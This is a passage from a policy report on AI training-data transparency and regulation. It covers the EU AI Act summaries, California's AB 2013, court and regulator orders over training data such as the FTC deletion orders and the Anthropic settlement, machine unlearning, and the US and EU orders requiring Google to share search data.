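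But a developer can train on web pages without crawling them itself. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, counts as a public dataset on the form, so a developer that relies on it gives a name and a link instead of a list of domains. A developer has to name a public dataset only if it is large, meaning that it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type, so no developer has to name more than 33 datasets of one type.

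The Commission designed the form to protect trade secrets. It requires the most detail about material that anyone can download and the least about licensed data, because the owners already know about the contract. Developers don't have to list individual works or reveal how much of the data came from each source. The think tank Open Future had proposed exact figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for settling on broad ranges. The ranges for text are already too low to distinguish many models. Maynard found in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, both fall in the top range.

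This duty, like the Act's others for general-purpose models, began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it significantly.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its wider powers over general-purpose models include evaluating them and restricting access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the European Commission has ruled out checking whether a developer used a particular work.

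### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics that a developer must cover on its website:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
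- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which ranges are allowed
- the types of data
- whether the data includes material protected by intellectual property rights
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
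- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

California's AB 2013 overlaps a lot with the EU law, but it also requires a statement about copyrighted material and personal information. It doesn't require the names of crawlers and domains, as the EU law does. California has no standard form and requires only a "high-level summary". AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

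The first training data statements published under California's law were very general, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). OpenAI lists public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of its collection to around 2018. Because it describes all its systems together, readers can't tell how the data differed from one model to the next.

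### The first audit

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) judges the European summaries by breaking the Commission's form into 242 checks. For instance, a developer's name and contact details are marked separately. Each check scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and more important checks carry more weight. The marks are combined into two scores. The transparency score depends on whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score depends on how easily people can obtain and understand the information.

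In January 2026 the researchers looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They found four from smaller developers, for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss public model Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and Bria AI's Bria 3.2. Microsoft had also published a "data summary" for its Phi-4 model, with a layout like the official form. The researchers graded it too, although Microsoft didn't present it as the document the law requires. The table shows the scores as percentages, and every row except the last is for transparency.

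| Part of the summary | SmolLM3 | Apertus | Bielik | Phi-4 | Bria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 69 | 87 | 89 | 87 | 70 |
| General information | 74 | 75 | 87 | 71 | 70 |
| Public datasets | 96 | 100 | 87 | 4 | 100 |
| Private datasets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 100 |
| Crawled data | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0 | 100 |
| User data | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Synthetic and other data | 60 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 100 |
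| Data processing | 92 | 100 | 99 | 52 | 100 |
| Overall transparency | 83 | 93 | 88 | 33 | 87 |
| Overall usefulness | 86 | 97 | 71 | 25 | 95 |

Many of the perfect scores came from answering "no". SmolLM3 and Apertus got full marks for crawled data because their developers had run no crawler. Bria trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data, so it could score well without revealing much. The low marks are easier to interpret. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

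The scores measure how well a developer completed the form, not whether its answers were true. One researcher graded each summary and then went over the grades with a second, so the two judgements weren't independent. The researchers also treated the optional fields as compulsory, which lowers the score of a company that did only what the law requires.

Blankvoort and colleagues take the good scores as evidence that developers can write high-quality summaries. That is true of open developers, which want people to know what they trained on, but the scores are weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google, whose rivals and copyright opponents would study every line of a summary.

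### After enforcement began

Large companies were slow to comply while nobody could fine them. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only brief descriptions of the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both released after the disclosure duty began. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, suggested that developers were exploiting the year between the start of the duty and its enforcement.

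The number of summaries then rose quickly. Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 by early August (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026), and its running list had 80 by early December (AI Accountability Lab, *GPAI Training Transparency*). The prospect of fines probably contributed, but developers also released more models meanwhile, and the researchers kept searching. Some of the new summaries weren't due yet. Of the 16 still waiting for a grade in December, 12 were Microsoft's, including those for Phi-1 and Phi-2, small models from 2023.

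No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral got higher than a C+ for either transparency or usefulness. Only 15 of the 64 graded summaries got a B or better for transparency, and Nvidia was the only very large company among the developers of those 15.

In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Most developers mentioned well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages they had used. Mistral and others hadn't named their crawlers. Some companies used wording that committed them to very little. Microsoft, for example, said it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content.

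The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and the researchers found some of the others almost by accident. There is still no official register, so a copyright owner has to search each company's website. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office host all the summaries on one site with an online form, which would be a cheap improvement.

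The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one, including 14 of Google's. Some of these omissions may be lawful, because developers can use one summary for several models if its contents would be identical for each. Google publishes summaries for families of models, but the researchers think the models in each family differ too much to share one.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring in information that no summary would contain. Many of the requests concerned copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques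 de sécurité*.

*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of companies at more than 30. It reports that the copyright requests especially targeted developers that had published no summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office. In November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). As of early December, the AI Office doesn't seem to have fined anyone over a summary.

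### What an illustrator could find out

Suppose an illustrator has posted drawings since 2020 on her own website and on a large art-sharing site. She wants to know whether the image generator Midjourney trained on them.

In 2025 she would have learned almost nothing from Midjourney. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they publish. In the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* gave the company 0 for its data acquisition methods because it had disclosed none. Midjourney has since published two documents, each to comply with one of the new laws.

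The first is Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), its Californian statement. The illustrator could learn from it that Midjourney started collecting data in 2022, that it trains on billions of images, text and audiovisual items, and that some of this may be under copyright. The company claims "fair use", an American legal defence for copying without permission. Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the European document, contains no such statement about copyright, but it lists illustrations among the training images and gives 2023 as the start of crawling for the version 8 models. Together, the documents give her good reason to suspect that Midjourney used her work.

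She still couldn't learn whether either of her sites was a source. The European form requires a list of domains, but Midjourney mentions only ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". It cites confidentiality obligations instead of naming its crawlers, so she can't single them out in her robots.txt file, where website owners list the crawlers they want to keep away. She could turn away every crawler, but then search engines would stop reading her sites too. Midjourney also names no public dataset that she could search for her drawings.

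She would learn more from a properly completed form. The art-sharing site would almost certainly be in the top 10 percent of domains, while her own site, with a few hundred drawings, might not be. Even if both appeared, she wouldn't know which drawings Midjourney had used. The European Commission recommends that developers tell copyright owners on request whether they took content from a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

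She could get closer to an answer by suing. Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios have sued Midjourney over copyright, and in September 2026 a judge approved an agreement between the two sides. It requires Midjourney to copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Few illustrators could afford a case like this, and she won't learn anything from the studios' access unless the results come out in court.

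### xAI v. Bonta

xAI has challenged AB 2013 in federal court, in a case named after California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The company makes three main arguments. The first is that the law forces it to speak about how it builds its model Grok, in violation of the First Amendment. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. xAI also objects that the law's wording is unclear, and that the state would be taking its property unconstitutionally if it made the company publish trade secrets. Even a partial account of its sources, it says, could show rivals what data to collect.

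California replies that the statements are factual information about a product, like other disclosures that states can require under a less demanding test. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported that the state told the appeals court the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency. California also says that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

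On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He considered the statements likely to be commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI hadn't shown it would probably win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the argument on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers still have to comply during the appeal.

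If the law requires only general descriptions, as California argues in defending it, a statement like OpenAI's is probably enough. But such a statement does little to help people compare AI systems, which is one of the benefits California claims for the law. If the state required the names of datasets or websites, the statements would be more useful, but xAI's trade-secret argument would be stronger.

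xAI's case is weaker against general statements. The company has published a Californian statement, and European summaries for Grok 4.5 and a voice model, without saying much that a competitor could use. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions would remain open whichever side won. But if the judges chose strict scrutiny, proposals for more detailed compulsory disclosure, such as Cohen's, would face a much harder test in the United States.

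### Public disclosure and confidential access

Some people need published information because no regulator will act for them. A copyright owner needs to know which crawler to block or which company to sue, and a business choosing a model may want to know which languages the training data covered. Outside researchers can also notice things that officials miss. For example, the AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in the summary from Anthropic, which Reddit sued in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments.

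A list of every work used in training would serve copyright owners best. California lawmakers have considered a bill, AB 412, that would make developers identify the registered copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in a June 2026 Techdirt article that nobody could comply. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and some owners register software without showing the code to the public. He expects the burden to favour the largest AI companies.

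This is a strong objection to listing works by their copyright status, but it doesn't apply to listing domains, since a crawler needs the address of each page it downloads. A developer could also protect some of its trade secrets by offering a search service, where owners check their own domain or upload their own image, instead of publishing the whole list. It would need to verify ownership and limit the number of searches, or a competitor could reconstruct the list by checking one domain after another.

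More detailed disclosure won't necessarily change what developers do. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare training-data disclosure to nutrition labels on food, and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures are effective. For example, the name of a crawler would help the illustrator, but the number of training tokens would not, even though it is more precise than a size range.

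Other purposes call for confidential access. To confirm that a developer removed hazardous biology papers, an inspector would need the filter's rules, samples of the filtered dataset and preferably test results from models trained with and without it. Publishing all of this could direct people to the dangerous papers. An exact record of which pages a developer collects, and when, would help someone plant documents there. Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal to show large datasets to a government auditor and Hadfield's confidential register both suit these purposes better than a public form.

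The AI Office can already demand information privately, and could use this power to test the public summaries. It might ask Midjourney for its full list of domains, check it against the company's crawling records, and then require the company to publish the top 10 percent. This wouldn't involve checking individual works, which the Commission refuses to do. The public would have to trust the office to do this well, since outsiders would see only the corrected summary.

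## Case reports: orders over training data

A published summary can show what data a developer trained on, but it cannot force the developer to stop using the data or destroy it. Courts and regulators have done so under consumer protection, data protection and copyright law, most of which predates commercial chatbots.

### Deletion orders in the United States

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It first ordered a company, Cambridge Analytica, to destroy algorithms in 2019, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The Everalbum order followed in 2021.

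Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC (2021) alleged that the company turned on face recognition for all mobile users outside three US states and the EU, and gave them no way to turn it off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The order required the company to delete those photos and all the face-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote, in a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, that the FTC had let violators in earlier settlements keep technologies that "derive much of their value from ill-gotten data".

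By then the company had closed the app, renamed itself Paravision and begun selling face recognition to businesses. It said its newest model used no Ever data, so it may have had to delete only models it had already replaced. Everalbum also had to report on its compliance after a year, and the FTC said it would publish the report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

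The 2022 case against WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo relied on a children's privacy law. Kurbo had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their personal information without their parents' permission. The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and any "affected work product". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that this term includes models and algorithms, but JD Supra found no indication of which algorithms, if any, it covered in this case.

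The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Staff followed or accused innocent customers after false matches. In December 2023 the FTC treated this as an unfair practice and a breach of an earlier order on data security. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images and any models derived from them, and tell its suppliers to do the same. The company disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the system years earlier.

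All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC can force a company to delete a model. The models were all far smaller than leading language models.

### Data protection orders in Europe

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act against ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some users' data, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. The Garante let ChatGPT return within weeks, after OpenAI had published a privacy notice, added an age check and given Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used in training.

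In its final decision, in November 2024, the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, fined it €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public awareness campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, and under the GDPR the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base normally leads the case.

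When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek in January 2025 what personal data it collected and trained on, the Chinese companies behind the service replied that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the ban was still in force in March 2026 and had effectively excluded the service from the Italian market. The ban didn't change DeepSeek's dataset, and Italians can still use its models through other companies because DeepSeek publishes the weights.

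Ireland's Data Protection Commission had more influence over what went into a model. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train on the public posts of European adults on Facebook and Instagram. By the time Meta went ahead in May 2025, it had made objecting easier for users and added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output.

In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts. The case ended in September when X agreed to stop permanently, but the agreement covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In April 2025 the commission opened a new inquiry into how X had used public posts to train Grok.

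### The Anthropic settlement

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and also bought and scanned printed books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. "Anthropic had no entitlement to use pirated copies for a central library," he wrote, as quoted in JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

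After the second half of that ruling, a jury could have awarded damages of anywhere from about $360 million to $72 billion against Anthropic, because US law allows between $750 and $150,000 per work in most cases and the final list had 482,460 works. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before fees. A new judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By April, owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments should go out in the week of 23 November.

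Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must also destroy every file it downloaded from the two collections, and every copy made from those files, within 30 days of the final judgment. It has to certify this in writing to the authors' lawyers. It may keep its scans of printed books.

The destruction clause seems to protect more authors than the payments do, because it also covers books without a timely US copyright registration. Those books did not qualify for money, which left out many authors whose work Anthropic had downloaded.

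The settlement makes an exception for files that Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve. About 100 authors and publishers left the settlement and sued separately, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), and Anthropic may have to keep some of the files as evidence for those cases.

The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete or change its models. One author asked the court to order their deletion, and the judge replied that this went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had not used any part of the two collections to train a commercially released language model. If that is true, destroying the files removes nothing from Claude. The settlement does not grant a licence to train, and authors can still sue over what Claude writes or over anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025.

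### Court rulings on training

American judges disagree about when training on copyrighted work is fair use. In a case against Meta, decided in the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training without permission would usually be unlawful. According to Contreras (2026), he still ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had argued their case badly. Morrison Foerster (2026) sees a consensus forming that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative", meaning that it puts the works to a very different use. Such a finding favours the developer.

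The first appeal court to rule on the question sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search tool from material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points in court decisions. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, sells a competing tool. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the finding that Ross had infringed copyright and called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

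In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) reads the decision as a warning to chatbot developers. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, argues that the court should not have given the headnotes any copyright protection. The decision probably matters most for products that compete directly with their source, as Ross's did. It had little effect on Ross, which had shut down in 2021.

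The New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft could have larger consequences, because the newspaper asked the court to order the destruction of models and training sets that contain its articles. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers in the combined litigation say it involves 10.8 million works, and that they were still waiting for a ruling on fair use in early November. The US Justice Department has supported the fair-use defence.

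The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on AI training. Its first generative AI case comes from Hungary, where the publisher Like Company sued Google over the chatbot Gemini. Advocates general advise the court before it decides, and on 3 November Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised it not to answer the questions about training. One reason was that nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Publishers can hardly show this while developers decline to name the sites they crawl.

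Szpunar discussed training anyway, and argued that it involves copying works but that allowing it under the EU's exception for text and data mining would neither conflict with normal sales of those works nor unreasonably harm their owners. If the court eventually agreed, European publishers would have to rely mainly on opting out in advance.

### A dataset withdrawn without an order

LAION, a German nonprofit, released the LAION-5B dataset in March 2022. It contains more than five billion links to images, with captions, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 entries that he suspected led to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed over 1,000 of them. LAION took the dataset offline almost at once.

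LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its LAION-5B dataset, in August 2024. Child-protection groups, including the Internet Watch Foundation, had supplied lists of known abuse images and links, and LAION removed 2,236 matching links. It also gave people who held the old dataset a way to clean their copies.

No authority had ordered any of this. Thiel could do the work because LAION had published the whole dataset, while the datasets of OpenAI or Midjourney are closed to researchers like him. This openness also made the problem harder to correct, because anyone could have downloaded the old version in the 21 months before LAION took it down. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the month of the re-release and described this as the planned retirement of an old model, but copies remained in use.

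### What stays in the model

| Case | Legal basis | Effect on the data | Effect on trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Deceptive practices | Deleted photos from closed accounts | Had to delete them |
| WW/Kurbo | Children's privacy | Deleted children's data | Had to delete any that existed |
| Rite Aid | Unfair practices | Deleted images | Had to delete them |
| ChatGPT in Italy | GDPR | Users could opt out of later training | None |
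| DeepSeek in Italy | GDPR | Stopped processing Italians' data | None |
| Meta in Ireland | GDPR | Nearly a year's delay, then new safeguards | Trained later, under new conditions |
| X in Ireland | GDPR | Stopped using some posts | No deletion announced |
| Anthropic | Copyright | Must destroy pirated books | None |
| LAION-5B | None | Withdrawn and cleaned | Copies stayed in use |

Deleting a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. The developer also cannot find and erase the weights that came from one person's photo, because each training example slightly changes a huge number of weights and later examples change the same ones again.

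Models memorise some passages word for word, and courts disagree about the legal consequences. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts could make the models reproduce them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the images. A court that follows the Munich ruling has a better legal basis for ordering changes to a model.

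The only sure way to remove the influence of some data is to train the model again without it. Repeating the training run for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 26 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of top speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed in its cost estimate, that comes to about $53 million. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million. The developer would then have to repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests, and any models distilled from the old one would still carry traces of the data. A judge might reasonably refuse to order all this work over a few hundred hospital records.

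In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to remove data that takes less computation than retraining the whole system. The developer divides the dataset into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which makes it weaker, and the developer has to choose this design before training starts.

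Most research on removing material from language models tries to make a finished model forget it. The developer trains the model a little more, in a way that worsens its performance on the unwanted material. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich, two Microsoft researchers, used about one chip-hour to make a version of Llama 2 stop recalling the Harry Potter books. The model's original training had taken 184,000 chip-hours.

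Such methods often hide knowledge without removing it. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models treated with several of them kept 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight in four bits, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 percent. A regulator that ordered this kind of removal would have to test the model with ordinary prompts, then again after compression and after further training.

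### Whether existing law is enough

These cases establish that courts and regulators have some power over training data and, in the FTC's settlements, over the models too. They are much weaker evidence of how often that power works, because lawyers and journalists write about the orders that succeed and few people hear about complaints that authorities drop.

The European investigations of ChatGPT are an exception because many of them became public. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened cases in 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that by March 2026 only Italy's investigation had produced a final decision about the launch period, and the Court of Rome had just annulled that decision.

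Opponents of new rules on inputs can still use these cases to make a good argument. The FTC applied a 1914 law to face-recognition models. Italy secured changes to ChatGPT within a month, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and a $1.5 billion payment gives every developer a reason to check where its books came from. Judges can also work from the facts of a particular dispute instead of having to guess, as legislatures do, which datasets will cause trouble. If existing law can do all this, new disclosure duties and licences might mostly add paperwork.

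Remedies tend to come late. Anthropic finished downloading the pirated books in 2022 and did not have to destroy them until August 2026. Thomson Reuters waited more than six years for its appeal ruling. A developer can train several generations of models in that time. None of the orders against the large language-model companies required them to undo a model's training.

The cases also depend on somebody who has a claim and can afford to pursue it. The authors who sued Anthropic had registered copyrights, which entitled them to large fixed damages, and lawyers willing to work for a share of the proceeds. An author who never registered would have had to prove a specific loss. In Viljoen's tattoo example, Ben has no claim over Adam's photograph. Nobody would sue a developer for training on a hazardous biology paper it had licensed, because the publisher would have been paid and the people at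 risk wouldn't know about it.

The pause in Ireland is the best evidence that existing law can work in time. The GDPR requires companies to inform people about new uses of their data, so Meta told its users about the plan a few weeks before it was due to start. Campaigners complained, and the commission stepped in before training began. Copyright owners get no such warning. A rule requiring developers to notify an authority before a large training run would create the same chance to intervene over other kinds of data, and authorities could then rely more on existing law.

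## Case reports: orders that open platforms

Large platforms hold data that AI developers want, such as a search engine's record of what people look for and which results they choose. They also decide which AI services reach the public, because they control phones, messaging apps and search pages. Google does both. Its search engine has about 90 percent of the world market, and 60 percent of EU users have a device that runs its Android software.

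Most orders that open platforms come from competition law and are meant to help rivals. A search company that receives Google's data may build a better product, but the public doesn't learn anything from this about how either company builds AI.

### What search records are worth to a chatbot

A language model learns nothing new after its training ends, so a chatbot answers questions about this week's news by searching the web and basing its answer on the pages it finds, which is called grounding. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) reports that the European Commission considers Google's chatbots better at finding web content than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot, because Google has so many records of past searches.

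If many people type "jaguar", click nothing, and then type "jaguar car", a search engine can learn to suggest the second query to the next person. Google receives enough searches to learn such patterns even for unusual subjects, while a small engine may get a rare query once a year. Better results attract more users, who supply more data.

### The American judgment

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive distribution agreements. He later refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He explained in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the remedies had to cover generative AI so that Google couldn't extend its dominance from search into chatbots.

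The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to give "qualified competitors" some of the data behind its index, the catalogue of web pages that it searches. For each page, they get the address, the times Google first saw it and last visited it, a spam score, a device-type flag and a note of any duplicates. They don't get a copy of the page or the signals Google uses to rank it. A competitor could use the addresses to direct its crawler but would still have to fetch the pages itself.

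Google must also share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed, two systems that help it choose and order results. It must do so at least twice, and the court will set the exact number. A competitor can buy ready-made search results from Google for five years. In the first year, it may use them for at most 40 percent of its American queries. The limit then falls, to push the competitor towards building its own search engine.

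Part of the judgment concerns access to users. Google can't require phone manufacturers to install its Gemini assistant as a condition of licensing its app store, and it can't pay them to keep rival AI products off their phones. Contracts that pay for a default position must end after a year.

The judgment also creates a Technical Committee of five experts, paid for by Google, to monitor compliance. The experts can question Google's staff, inspect its systems and study its source code and algorithms. Few public bodies have such wide access to the workings of an AI company. But the committee may use this access only to enforce the judgment, it reports to the governments that brought the case, and its members can't make public statements about its activities. If the members noticed that Google's AI answers gave dangerous medical advice, they would have no mandate to act.

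KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, warned that the judge had cut the data-sharing proposals so much that they might achieve little. Google's index appears to be at least ten times larger than its nearest rival's. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) makes the broader complaint that the court left Google with the advantages it had gained illegally. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government.

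Google and the governments have both appealed. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), the governments want to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google also asked Judge Mehta to suspend the sharing of data and search results during the appeal. He refused in May 2026 because the sharing was still months away and nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm it might do, as quoted in MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google can ask again. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December.

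### The European decision

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The EU doesn't have to win a monopoly case before these duties apply. The DMA requires gatekeepers that run search engines to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair terms. Google has had to comply since March 2024.

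Google's first attempt to share its search data is the best evidence so far of how a duty to share data can fail. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. This rule removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries. The data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived, and a full quarter of data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. PPC Land reports that after two years the programme had one customer, which had taken only a small sample.

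On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified in detail how Google must comply. The decision doesn't find that Google broke the law, and it imposes no fine. The table compares its terms with the American ones.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get the data | Competitors with a plan to invest in search, including makers of AI chatbots | Search engines, including chatbots that search, with at least 50,000 monthly EU users |
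| User data | Whatever Google used for two named systems | Queries, results shown, their positions, clicks and time spent |
| How often | At least twice | Daily, at least seven days after the search |
| Permitted use | Running a search engine, search adverts or an AI product | Improving search; no training of general-purpose AI models |
| Price | Marginal cost | Cost of sharing, plus a limited return on capital |
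| Checks on recipients | Security audits and yearly recertification | Independent audit before access, within six months and then yearly |
| Start | Awaits agreed privacy safeguards | January 2027 |

Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission replied that a chatbot's search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages as any search engine does. The Commission also banned using the records to train general-purpose models, so OpenAI could use them to improve ChatGPT's searches but not to train its next language model. This ban is the clearest example in either case of an authority deciding what platform data may go into AI. Cohen, who wants to keep user engagement data out of training sets, might approve of the ban but wonder why authorities should spread such data at all.

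The decision covers Google's AI Mode and the AI Overviews that appear above ordinary results, but for now it excludes Gemini's own data. Google appealed in September. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes Google's objection to sharing people's private searches "without sufficient anonymization".

### Privacy, security and investment

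In 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million search queries with the users' names replaced by numbers. Reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches, which they could link because they all carried the same number.

The European method tries to break that connection. Google must remove account names and internet addresses, put the records in random order, and link no more than three queries from the same user. It must then drop queries containing words used by fewer than 50 people (Rijo, 2026, *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*). Finally, each record must match the region, device type and language of at least 1,000 users. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, 95 percent of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

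Google's old rule would almost certainly remove the query "knee surgery cycling Ghent" from the data, because 30 people would have to type those exact words for it to stay. The new rule can keep it, since each word is common. This makes the data much more useful for studying unusual searches, but a colleague who knows that one cyclist in Ghent has a bad knee might still guess who typed the query.

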